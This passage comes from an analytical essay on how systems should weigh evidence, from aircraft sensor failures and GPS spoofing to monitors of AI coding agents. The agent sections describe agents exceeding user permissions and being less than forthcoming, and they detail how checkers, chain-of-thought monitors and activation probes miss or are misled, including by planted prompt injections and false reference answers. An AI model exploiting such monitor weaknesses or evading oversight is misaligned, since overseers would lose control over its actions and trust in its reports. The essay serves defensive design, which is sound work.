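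Boeing still lets MCAS run on a single sensor in one case, when the computers detect an electrical failure in the other sensor. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and such a failure could cause only one command of at most 2.5 degrees.

### Three sensors and a flawed filter

When two sensors disagree, software can tell that one is wrong but not which, so the redesigned MCAS switches off. An aircraft that needs a usable reading throughout the flight carries three sensors. The Airbus A330 has three, but in 2008 one faulty unit still caused an A330 to pitch towards the ground.

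Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three flight-data units began to send brief, wildly wrong values. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), states that two minutes later the flight computers responded to false spikes in the angle of attack by commanding the nose down. The sudden drop injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers. An interim ATSB report found that the other two units had worked correctly.

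The weakness was in the rule that combined the three readings. The computers normally used the average of readings 1 and 2 and compared all three to detect errors. If reading 1 or 2 suddenly jumped, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the live readings. This filtered out a single spike, but if another spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as valid.

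Suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the false spike is 50. The average of the two readings is 26 degrees, while the middle value of all three is still 2. Always taking the middle value would have excluded any number of spikes from one unit, whatever their timing. Averaging evens out small differences between working sensors, but it depends entirely on the filter to keep large errors out.

Airbus kept the average but changed the filter. According to an ATSB notice (2011), the new version has no 1.2-second hold. It compares the three readings, monitors each for erratic swings, and rejects an erratic source for the rest of the flight.

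This accident weakens one of the main arguments for fixed roles, that a short rule is easy to check completely, because the rule was short and nobody had checked the case that caused the accident. Ordinary flying was unlikely to reveal the flaw. Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* quotes the investigators' finding that this was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. The same kind of unit had sent similar bad data on two other flights without causing an upset. A fixed rule makes it possible to test for such cases, but somebody has to think of the test. Here, a simulation might have found the flaw in an afternoon, for example with 50 runs that fed in pairs of spikes from 0.1 to 5 seconds apart, in steps of a tenth of a second.

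### Keeping the range that most sensors share

In 1990 the computer scientist Keith Marzullo published a way to combine sensor readings without a filter. Each sensor reports a range that contains the true value as long as the sensor is working. If at most *f* of the *n* sensors are faulty, the true value must lie in at least *n* − *f* of the ranges. The method returns the range from the lowest value that meets this condition to the highest, which is therefore guaranteed to contain the true value.

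Suppose four altimeters report 98–102, 99–103, 101–105 and 140–144 metres, and at most one is faulty. The rule selects the values that at least three ranges share, which are 101–102 metres. The average of the four midpoints is 111.5 metres, which is outside all four ranges.

The result always contains the true value, because at least *n* − *f* sensors work and each of their ranges contains that value. With at least 3*f* + 1 sensors, the result is also no wider than the range of at least one working sensor. The result's lowest and highest values each lie in at least *n* − *f* ranges, so at least *n* − 2*f* ranges contain both. That is more than *f* ranges, so at least one of them belongs to a working sensor. Four sensors therefore tolerate one fault, and seven tolerate two.

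With only 2*f* + 1 sensors, the result is still no wider than some sensor's range, but that sensor may be the faulty one. With fewer sensors, the result can be any width.

| Sensors | Faults tolerated if the result must be no wider than a working sensor's range | Faults tolerated if any sensor's range may set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 |

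The guarantee holds for deliberately false readings as well as faults. A reading far from the others, such as 140–144, has no effect on the result. A more plausible false reading makes the result less precise. If the fourth altimeter reported 99–103, the result would widen from 101–102 to 99–103, but it would still contain the true altitude and be no wider than a working altimeter's own range. A designer can establish this limit without data on how attackers behave, which is not possible with any trained model.

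The designer needs to know how many sensors can be wrong at once. If two of the four altimeters wrongly read 140–144, no value lies in three ranges, so the rule returns nothing, which at least reveals a fault. If three wrongly read 140–144, the rule returns 140–144 with no sign of trouble. The designer must therefore count independent sources. Two satellite receivers on one aircraft count as one, because the same false signal can make both wrong.

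### False satellite signals

Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so receivers can't determine their position. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeit ones, so receivers report a false position. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers spoofing the greater risk because crews may not notice it immediately. Much spoofing comes from military activity near conflict zones, and airliners are often not the target.

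A false satellite position spreads widely because many systems use it. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a set of slides for an aviation conference, traces it through a Boeing airliner to the displays, the autopilot, the terrain warning system and the transmitter that reports the aircraft's position to others. Some of these systems check the satellite position against other sensors, but their designers had ordinary failures in mind, and the slides describe the checks' effectiveness against spoofing as "unquantified". Many functions take the time and date from satellites without any check.

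Boeing collected data from 841 of its 777s and 45 of its 787s. Of the 305,510 flights up to May 2025, about 30% had symptoms of interference. Of the affected flights, 72% lost the signal, 19% had position errors and 9% had errors in the date or time. About 5.6% of all flights therefore had a false position at some stage. Most of the affected flights recovered before landing, but 8%, or about 7,000, did not.

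Other counts give very different pictures of the scale:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Boeing 777 and 787 flights with any symptom, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 30% |
| GPS signal losses that aircraft recorded in 2021 | 28.1 per 1,000 flights |
| The same in 2023 | 39.9 per 1,000 flights |
| The same in 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 per 1,000 flights |
| Reported jamming, 2025 against 2023 | up 67% |
| Reported spoofing, 2025 against 2023 | up 193% |

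The signal-loss figures come from *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association, and the reported incidents come from its annual safety report, IATA (2026). Recorded losses rose by 43% between 2023 and 2025, less than reported jamming, so reports may have risen partly because crews have become more likely to file them. Recorded losses are not a reliable measure of how fast spoofing has grown, because a spoofed receiver may not lose its signal. Boeing's much higher share is based on long-haul aircraft and includes milder symptoms.

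Reports probably miss most spoofing. A manager at Honeywell, which sells navigation equipment, told Aviation Week's *Spoofing* that EASA had counted 6,000 spoofing events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach, and that the true number was believed to be 50 times higher. The problem persisted in late November 2026, when Ankara headed the list of affected airspace on EASA's website. Ankara had also ranked first in Boeing's data, with symptoms on 77% of flights there.

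### Whether to obey "PULL UP"

A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system calls out "PULL UP", and pilots learn to climb at once because they may have only seconds. The warning is a trigger, even though a person carries out the action. When spoofing gives the system a false position, it can warn of a mountain that is not there.

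EASA's July bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) reports false terrain warnings in cruise, descent, approach and landing. Some led pilots to climb steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. Terrain warnings take priority over warnings about other aircraft, so a false one can suppress a true traffic alert just as the aircraft climbs through other aircraft's altitudes. Murphy's slides describe false climb warnings as the most severe cockpit threat that a European task force on interference identified.

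IATA also lists the opposite error, missing "Pull up" calls, among the consequences of interference. According to a 2024 workgroup's summary on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation body, the warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even once the true signal returns. The workgroup considered this the greatest safety concern and warned that crews were coming to accept the risk as normal.

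GNSS interference can cause a form of alarm fatigue in pilots. RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026) reports that an FAA guide for pilots lists mistrust of cockpit systems and late or wrong responses to alerts among the effects of interference. The FAA guide's latest revision also includes false terrain warnings among the signs by which crews can recognise interference, according to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*. A pilot who hears a terrain warning now has to decide whether the ground is close or the satellite signal is false.

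Regulators have not settled how pilots should respond to terrain warnings that GPS spoofing may have triggered. FAA slides from 2024 let pilots either ignore the alerts or follow the checklists and fly the mandatory manoeuvre. According to the slides, the spoken warnings cannot be muted. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup suggests switching off the look-ahead function at cruise altitude if the airline has an approved procedure for it. An airline pilot told KION in 2026 that some crews already silence the alarms with a switch that inhibits terrain warnings.

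The bulletin from July 2026 recommends training, checks against other navigation aids and the manufacturer's instructions, but none of this is mandatory. EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (February 2026) lists common procedures for false terrain warnings as a task still to be completed through ICAO. Boeing is working on software updates to make the warning system more resilient. Formally, the warning is still mostly a trigger for action, but crews in affected areas increasingly treat it as a reason to check other sources.

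The workgroup's distinction by altitude makes sense. No mountain reaches 30,000 feet, so every terrain warning at 37,000 feet is false. Excluding the signal there loses no real warnings, provided the crew remembers to restore it before descending.

Near the ground, the choice is much harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that one approach in a million is heading for terrain and that the system detects 95% of those. If it gives a false warning on one approach in 100,000, about 9% of warnings are real. If spoofing raises the false warnings to one approach in 100, only about one warning in 10,500 is real. Even then, a pilot with no other information should climb unless a needless climb has more than about a one in 10,500 chance of causing an equally bad accident. The risk is probably lower than that in empty airspace, but it might be higher in crowded airspace with traffic alerts held back.

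A second source would resolve many of these cases. An airliner's radio altimeter measures the height above the ground without satellites, by bouncing a signal off the surface. A high, steady reading is good evidence against a warning that the ground is seconds away, but weaker evidence against a warning of a cliff ahead. Inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's movement from its last known position, can reveal a sudden jump in the position calculated from satellite signals. But some aircraft correct their inertial position with satellite data, so the two may not be independent. The workgroup advises crews to switch off this mixing where they can.

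### When a car discards the correct reading

Requiring confirmation can also hide a danger that one sensor has measured correctly. Openpilot, a driver-assistance system that people can install in ordinary cars, used a hand-written rule to combine its camera and radar. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, describe the rule:

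1. If the car is moving very slowly and the radar shows a vehicle close ahead, use the radar.
2. Otherwise, if the camera has no detection with more than 50% confidence, treat the road as clear.
3. If it has one, use the radar reading that best matches it. If none matches, use the camera's own estimate.

Radar can therefore trigger action at very low speed. At higher speeds, it can only corroborate, by refining what the camera has found.

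In one simulated drive, a cyclist cut in 2.9 metres ahead of a car running Openpilot. The radar measured the distance as 3.9 metres, while the camera estimated 11.8 metres with 13.5% confidence. Because the camera's confidence was below 50%, Openpilot treated the road as clear, and the car accelerated into the cyclist. Under Mobileye's rule, which lets either channel trigger braking, the car would have braked. It would also have braked for many of the harmless reflections that radar picks up, which is presumably why Openpilot's rule gave the camera the deciding role.

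Zhong and colleagues searched for crashes like this by varying the simulated traffic. Whenever the car crashed, they replayed the same drive with a rule that always chose the more accurate sensor. If that prevented the crash, they attributed the crash to the original rule. They found more than 150 such errors across two rules, the hand-written one and a statistical filter that tracks objects over time.

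The number is a poor guide to how often such crashes happen on real roads, because the search was designed to find them. The comparison rule was also unrealistic because it chose the sensor using the other vehicle's true position, which is not available to a car. Some of the errors may therefore have been unavoidable under any practical rule. But a practical rule would have helped in the cyclist's case, because braking lightly on a close radar reading alone would have reduced the impact.

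### Falsifying one input to a trained model

A trained model could in principle learn when to rely on the radar rather than the camera, but its training data contain few sensor faults and usually no deliberate deception. Even without an attacker, such models can rely too heavily on one source.

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues attacked models that recognise actions in video, detect objects on the road and judge a speaker's sentiment, altering one input at a time. In all three tasks, one altered input could outweigh correct information from the others, because ordinary training does not reward a model for noticing that one source contradicts the rest.

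Cheng, Choi and colleagues found the same for cars in *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024). They attacked six models that combine cameras with lidar by altering only the camera images, and succeeded against all six. A model's detection score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model finds more objects and makes fewer false detections. The attack cut this score from 0.824 to 0.353 in one case, and in another test it cut the score for a chosen object from 0.728 to 0.156. The lidar data were intact throughout, so a separate lidar channel, as in Mobileye's design, would have detected as much as before.

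Positioning systems have a similar weakness. In *Drift with Devil* (2020), Shen, Won and colleagues studied a system for self-driving cars that combines lidar, inertial sensors and satellite positions, using a statistical filter instead of a trained network. When they added simulated false satellite positions to recordings of real drives, the most effective settings led the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts through the false positions alone, although the other sensors were working. The filter gives each source more weight when the others are uncertain. This works best when errors are random, but it sometimes gives a false source almost complete control.

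The best-known defence is a learned version of voting. Yang and colleagues trained part of their model to identify the input that disagrees with the others and then rely mostly on a combination that excludes it. Against attacks on one source, this improved on the best earlier methods by 7.8% to 25.2% for recognising actions, 19.7% to 48.2% for detecting objects and 1.6% to 6.7% for judging sentiment, without reducing performance on unaltered data. The wide ranges suggest that the benefit depends heavily on which source the attacker alters. These improvements are averages over tests, whereas Marzullo's rule gives a limit that holds despite any single false reading.

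Fixed limits on each source's score would give a firmer guarantee. These attacks mostly made real objects disappear, so the lower limit matters here. Suppose the car brakes at a total score of 1 or more, and the lidar gives a pedestrian a score of 6. A falsified camera image that subtracts 9 would bring the total to −3, and the car would not brake. If the camera could subtract at most 4, the total would be at least 2 and the car would brake. However, the car would also brake more often for false lidar readings that the camera correctly contradicts.

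Limiting what a single sensor can trigger on its own does not help if one object deceives both sensors. Cao, Wang and colleagues built such objects and reported in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) that systems combining the two sensors failed to detect them more than 90% of the time. Cameras and lidar are less independent than their different physical principles suggest, because both depend on an object's shape and surface. Radar might have been a better second source.

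### Matching limits to the cost of doing nothing

The accidents and experiments support fixed limits on what one sensor can do, with trained scores used within those limits where there is enough data. The limits should vary by system, giving a single sensor less power where a false action is dangerous and doing nothing is safe, and more where doing nothing can kill.

| Decision | If the system wrongly acts | If it wrongly does nothing | Suitable role for one sensor |
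|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS pushes the nose down | The aircraft may crash | The controls feel too light in rare manoeuvres | Corroborator |
| Terrain warning at cruise altitude | A needless climb through traffic | Nothing, as no ground is that high | Excluded |
| Terrain warning near the ground | A needless climb | The aircraft may hit the ground | Trigger, unless an independent height reading contradicts it |
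| A car brakes for an obstacle | A car behind may hit it | It may hit a person | Trigger for light braking, corroborator for full braking |

These accidents do not settle whether fixed roles or learned fusion is better, because airliners do not use trained models to combine these sensors. Hand-written rules played a part in all three accidents, as supporters of learned fusion can point out, but supporters of fixed roles can reply that the repairs to both aircraft also consisted of changes to hand-written rules, with no training. There is also no common basis for comparing how often each design fails, because the failures of fixed roles come from investigations of real accidents, while those of trained fusion come from simulations and altered data sets, where researchers were looking for them.

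For cars, researchers could make a direct comparison without much difficulty by building three systems from the same recorded drives: a vote among separate channels, a model trained jointly on all the sensors, and the same model with limits on how much each source can add or subtract. They would tune all three to the same rate of needless braking on unaltered data, then corrupt one channel at a time. The corruption should include ordinary faults, such as spikes, frozen readings and miscalibration, as well as readings falsified by testers who know how each system works. They would need about 430 hazards for each type of corruption to distinguish a system that misses 5% of hazards from one that misses 10%.

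If the limited model detected nearly as many hazards as the unlimited one on clean data and clearly more with a corrupted channel, that would be strong evidence for limits. If the vote did just as well in both conditions, there would be little reason to train a model to combine the signals. If the unlimited model still detected hazards when testers who knew how it worked tried to fool it, the case for limits would be much weaker.

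For terrain warnings, manufacturers could replay recordings of flights through spoofed airspace and count the false warnings that a check against the radio altimeter and inertial sensors would remove. They would also have to replay past flights that came close to the ground and count the real warnings that the check would have silenced or delayed.

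## Which evidence may stop an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages. A monitor can check each action and stop the dangerous ones. Like an aircraft's computers, the monitor may have to work from false evidence. But much of its evidence is text, and an agent that supplies false information can also give reasons to believe it, which a faulty sensor can't do.

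Here the system acts by blocking, so a false alarm stops a harmless action and a miss lets a dangerous one through.

In March 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each described how they monitor agents that write code. Anthropic's checker never receives the agent's explanations, while OpenAI's monitor reads everything, including the reasoning the agent writes before it acts.

### A checker that never reads the agent's explanations

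Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its manual mode it asks the user before most commands, and users approve 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a second language model takes the user's place:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can do little harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project.
2. For other actions, the checker reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It answers only "block" or "allow", with an instruction to block when in doubt.
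3. If the answer is "block", the checker reads the same text again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.
5. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

One kind of signal can only escalate a case, as in the cascade that Anthropic uses against requests for weapons, and a second kind can block an action on its own.

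Anthropic withholds the agent's messages and the output of its commands from the checker. The messages could lead the checker to make a bad decision, for example if the agent wrote that the user had already approved the action. The output can include text from other people, such as a web page or file, which may contain instructions planted to redirect the agent (prompt injection). A separate program scans the output for such instructions, but it can only add a warning to what the agent reads.

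Anthropic argues that the checker rarely needs the missing text. Sending a project's passwords to an unknown address is wrong whichever file the suggestion came from. But without that text, if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

Anthropic also tested giving the checker the agent's messages and the command output, and performance fell on a set of real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user allowed. When the checker saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for either result. The set has only 52 cases, so each changed verdict moves the miss rate by about two percentage points, which makes the test weak evidence for withholding the text. Anthropic also added back both kinds of text at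 once, so the test doesn't show which one lowered performance.

### What the second look costs

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls (commands and other actions) from its own employees' sessions. It measured misses on the 52 real cases and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real cases missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
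| First look alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both looks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

A miss rate of 17% is about nine cases of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, only about 1% of the actions flagged by the first look are dangerous, compared with 17% of those finally blocked. Over 100,000 actions, adding the second look prevents about 8,100 needless blocks but lets through about ten more dangerous actions. Because a needless block usually just makes the agent retry once, it might be better to block on the first look alone when a command could delete a company's database. That would be a poor rule for ordinary commands, because a session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions.

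In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the checker took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The checker had therefore misinterpreted evidence it already had. Adding the agent's explanations might well make this mistake more common, since they can include the agent's own account of what the user wanted.

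### Records that the agent did not write

Anthropic has since given the checker more information, but still withholds the agent's messages and the command output. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software now looks up whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, the checker receives the current state of the repository, which holds the project's code and its history.

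These additions followed a two-week test in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the revised checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes also raised the false-alarm rate, and an increase could offset some of the gain.

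The company also added rules that no judgement by the checker can override. Anthropic's configuration guide and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* give each kind of evidence a different role:

| Evidence | What it may do |
|---|---|
| A "hard deny" rule matches, for example against sending private data outside | Block the action, whatever the user or the checker's other rules allow |
| A "soft deny" rule matches, for example against overwriting shared history | Block the action unless a listed exception or the user's instruction clears it |
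| The user's message names the exact action | Clear a soft block |
| The user has set a limit, such as "don't push" | Block matching actions until the user lifts the limit |
| Repository status | Inform the checker's verdict |
| The agent's explanations and command output | Nothing |

A general request such as "clean up the repo" no longer counts as naming the action. This change addresses the mistake behind most of the earlier misses, though Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for the 52 cases. The agent's own view that a condition has been met can't lift a limit the user set.

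This design puts learned judgement inside fixed limits, but some limits are firmer than others. The checker reads the hard-deny rules as ordinary prose, so it can misread them. It also finds the user's limits by rereading the conversation, so a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long session. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a separate kind of deny rule, which the program applies before the action reaches the checker.

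Withholding output also makes the checker block some harmless commands. If an agent tries to delete a folder whose name appeared only in earlier output, the checker can't identify the folder, so it blocks the command. The agent can then retry with the full path in the command. This seems a good way to handle missing evidence, because the checker gets the one fact it needs without reading the surrounding text.

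### A monitor that reads everything

OpenAI's monitor reads the full record of a session, including what the agent saw, what it did and the reasoning it wrote. In March 2026 it covered 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic and ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. It sends more serious cases to people, who review them within 30 minutes. A review that comes minutes later can't stop a command that runs in a second, so the monitor's verdict is an escalate-only signal.

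The monitor detected agents trying to get around restrictions and to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not found real cases of sabotage or scheming. The monitor also flagged everything employees had reported on their own, but that doesn't establish its miss rate, since employees and the monitor may miss the same things.

OpenAI monitors agents' reasoning mainly because this works better than monitoring only their actions and final outputs. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) describes 13 tests in 24 simulated environments. Some change something in the agent's surroundings and check whether a monitor can tell why the agent's behaviour changed. Others check whether a monitor can predict misbehaviour, such as cheating on a programming task. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions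 and final outputs. Agents that reasoned for longer were also easier to monitor. There were exceptions, including a test for undue agreement with the user, where the reasoning revealed very little.

The two companies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different text. Anthropic's test restored the messages an agent writes for its user, along with command output, while OpenAI's tests used the reasoning an agent writes before it answers. When OpenAI asked agents follow-up questions about what they had done, a monitor that read their reasoning about those questions improved more than one that read only their replies. OpenAI concludes that models are "not forthcoming" in their answers to the user but reveal more in their reasoning.

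That advantage may not last. OpenAI does not penalize models in training for what they write in their reasoning, and it warns that changes in training could make the reasoning less informative. Even without direct pressure, a model could learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring answers. OpenAI found no meaningful decline in how informative the reasoning was in two large training runs. It later disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models during training. It again found no clear decline, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that reasoning models almost always fail at deliberately steering their written reasoning, which OpenAI considers encouraging.

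The monitor may be the same model as the agent, and if that model ever worked against its users, it might not report itself. OpenAI also checks each session with other monitors, some of them older models. This helps only to the extent that the models don't make the same errors.

The strongest arguments on each side are compatible. Anthropic worries that the agent's text could persuade a monitor to clear a dangerous action, while OpenAI has evidence that the reasoning reveals misbehaviour that actions alone do not. A designer could therefore let the reasoning raise suspicion but never lower it. In a system that adds up suspicion scores, the reasoning's score could never fall below zero. One monitor would judge the action without seeing the reasoning, and a second would read the reasoning and could only flag the action, not clear it. Anthropic describes the two kinds of monitoring as complementary,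 because an agent that hides its intentions still has to act, and one whose actions look harmless may reveal its intentions in its reasoning.

This arrangement would raise more false alarms than the action checker alone, because either monitor could flag a case. It is easiest to justify when a flag leads to a review or a retry. Neither company has reported a test of it.

### When the monitor knows the right answer

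Monitors often have another kind of evidence, such as a known correct answer or a set of tests that the agent's code should pass. But an agent can reach an acceptable result by an unacceptable route, in which case the result doesn't show what went wrong.

Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, gave eight language models 237 step-by-step solutions to hard physics questions and asked them to flag any that contained an error. The final answer was wrong in 83 solutions. Another 24 reached the right answer despite an error in an earlier step.

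Knowing the correct answer raised the monitors' average score from 0.64 to 0.80. The score is the average of the detection rate and the share of sound solutions left unflagged, so guessing gives 0.5. Detection rose by 30 percentage points on solutions with a wrong answer. On the 24 solutions that had the right answer but contained an error, detection fell by 8 points, with a margin of error from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise, so knowing the answer showed no sign of helping there.

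A program that only compares the two answers would score 0.89 on the same measure, more than the monitors' average, but would catch none of the 24. A developer who looked only at the overall score could easily mistake a monitor that compares answers for one that checks reasoning. Jointly trained models that rely on the easiest source pose the same danger.

The researchers then told seven of the monitors that the wrong answer a solution reached was correct. The monitors' rate of flagging faulty solutions was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they had no answer. In 177 instances, a monitor had found the exact faulty step when given no answer. The monitors passed 98 of these solutions when given the false answer, compared with two when given the true one.

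A monitor should therefore be able to use a reference answer to raise a flag but not to remove one. For a coding agent, a failed test would be good grounds to stop, but passed tests would not be grounds to ignore a suspicious command. This rule would lead to more false alarms. The monitors wrongly flagged 34% of sound solutions without the answer and 24% with it, and a system that never used the answer to clear a solution would lose that improvement.

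The evidence on right answers with faulty reasoning is limited, because only 24 solutions fit that description and only two of them had an error that undermined the argument for the answer. The effect of a false answer is much better established, because the researchers changed only the answer and left each solution unchanged.

### What a person's approval adds

Many safety plans treat a person's approval as the final confirming signal. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how reliable this approval is. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the command had no real effect.

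The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. These figures are enough to calculate how the testers and auto mode would do together.

| Who can block the command | Dangerous commands blocked (of 1,053) |
|---|---|
| The person alone | 143 |
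| The checker alone | 937 |
| Either of them | 943 |
| Only both together | 137 |

If either the checker or a person could block a command, the system would have caught six more commands than the checker alone, or 0.6% of the total. If a person had to confirm each block, the system would have missed 87% of all the commands. People refused 5% of the commands that the checker missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked, so their errors overlapped with the checker's.

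An approval was only weak evidence that a command was safe. The testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, and ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of all permission requests. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.89, which means an approval lowers the odds of danger by only 11%. A refusal is more informative, since it multiplies the odds by about 4.5. After 50 or more requests in a session, the testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands, down from 17% early on, so an approval at that point lowers the odds by about 2%. These ratios are rough because they combine data from two different groups of people.

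Anthropic was studying its own product, and the conditions probably made people look worse than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer who could lose a database. The study also compares only misses. A checker that blocked everything would have missed none of the 1,053 commands, so the result matters only alongside auto mode's low false-alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately.

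Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with this. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The harm grades also came from a model.

The study is strong evidence against asking a person to confirm every action, but it doesn't show that people are poor reviewers of a few selected cases. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in six of the actions auto mode blocked would be dangerous, so someone who reviewed only those would have much more reason to pay attention. Users already seem to take some decisions more seriously. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests, although many of the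 plan rejections probably concern quality rather than safety.

### Before a score may stop a task alone

OpenAI's monitor is a large language model, which is slow and expensive to run on every step. A probe on the agent's internal activations is fast enough to check the agent before each action. Developers usually report how well a probe ranks cases, but ranking cases well is not enough to justify letting it stop an action.

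The usual measure is the AUROC (called AUC in the glaucoma experiment), which here is the chance that a random unsafe case scores above a random harmless one. It averages over all thresholds, including many that raise too many false alarms to be usable, so a probe with a high AUROC can still fail in practice. For example, a probe could score 8% of harmless cases above every unsafe case and the other 92% below every unsafe case. Its AUROC would be 0.92. But if users can accept false alarms in only 5% of harmless cases, the threshold has to lie among that top 8%, and the probe catches no unsafe cases.

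Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found almost exactly this. The agent was a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and some of the text it read during its tasks contained planted instructions. The probes used its activations from just after it read that text to predict whether it would carry out the instructions. Gao ran each case up to ten times and counted it as detected if the probe raised an alarm on any unsafe attempt.

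In Gao's study, a secondary probe ranked single attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. But at a threshold meant to keep false alarms within 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. The main probe had an AUROC of 0.80 for whole cases and detected two of the 38. With so few cases, a probe that detected none could still have a true detection rate of up to about 8%. The test also had two fewer unsafe cases than the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance.

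Probes did better on two other tasks. The next table gives results for monitors that combine a probe with the visible text, again at a threshold meant to give a 5% false alarm rate.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Events detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes | 0.96 | 64% | 0.7% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.93 | 72% | 2.4% |
| Whether an agent will carry out planted instructions | 0.80 | 3% | 0% |

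Monitoring the visible text alone detected 38% of cases in the first task, so the probe added a great deal. In the third task, monitoring the text alone detected two of 38 cases, and the combined monitor detected one.

A threshold also needs enough harmless cases behind it. To be confident at level 1 − *δ* that the false-alarm rate is no higher than *α*, a developer needs at least

*m* = log *δ* / log(1 − *α*)

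independent harmless cases. The reason is that if the true rate were above *α*, the chance of seeing no false alarm in *m* cases would be below (1 − *α*)ᵐ. With 95% confidence, a 5% limit takes 59 cases and a 1% limit takes 299. That is the minimum for setting any threshold at all, namely at the highest score among those cases, and it promises nothing about how many real events lie above it. In a fourth task, Gao had only 23 suitable cases and set no threshold, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.87.

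Even a threshold set from enough cases can produce too many false alarms if conditions change. For the agent with planted instructions, Gao set a second threshold from 100 harmless cases to keep false alarms below 10%. On new cases, the main probe's false alarm rate was 18.7%. If the old and new cases had been alike, a rate that high would have occurred less than 0.2% of the time.

The limit must also apply to the right unit. A monitor that checks every step has many chances to raise a false alarm in one task. If it raises one with probability *p* at each of *n* steps, independently, the chance of at least one during a harmless task is

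1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Steps in the task | Harmless tasks with an alarm, at 5% per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

To raise false alarms in no more than 5% of 20-step tasks, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per step. If false alarms tend to recur within the same tasks, the share of tasks affected is lower, but it can never fall below the rate for one step. The chance of detecting a dangerous task may not rise with the number of steps in the same way, because the task might contain only one dangerous step.

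Auto mode needlessly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 33% of harmless tasks with 100 checked actions would have at least one needless block. That would be unacceptable if each block ended the task, but it is reasonable when the agent can try another way. One company that uses auto mode reports a block in about 10% of its sessions.

Allowing ten attempts per case makes Gao's test harder in the same way. When Gao counted only the first attempt and set new thresholds, the monitor that used visible text detected five of 14 unsafe cases, and the one that also used activations detected two. The main result is therefore not a forecast for an operator who never retries a task.

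A score should be allowed to stop a task alone only if its developer can report its detection rate at the threshold that will be used and its false-alarm rate per task on new tasks. A probe whose score doesn't meet that standard may still be useful if it is used only to trigger a more compute-intensive monitor.

### Counting sources instead of votes

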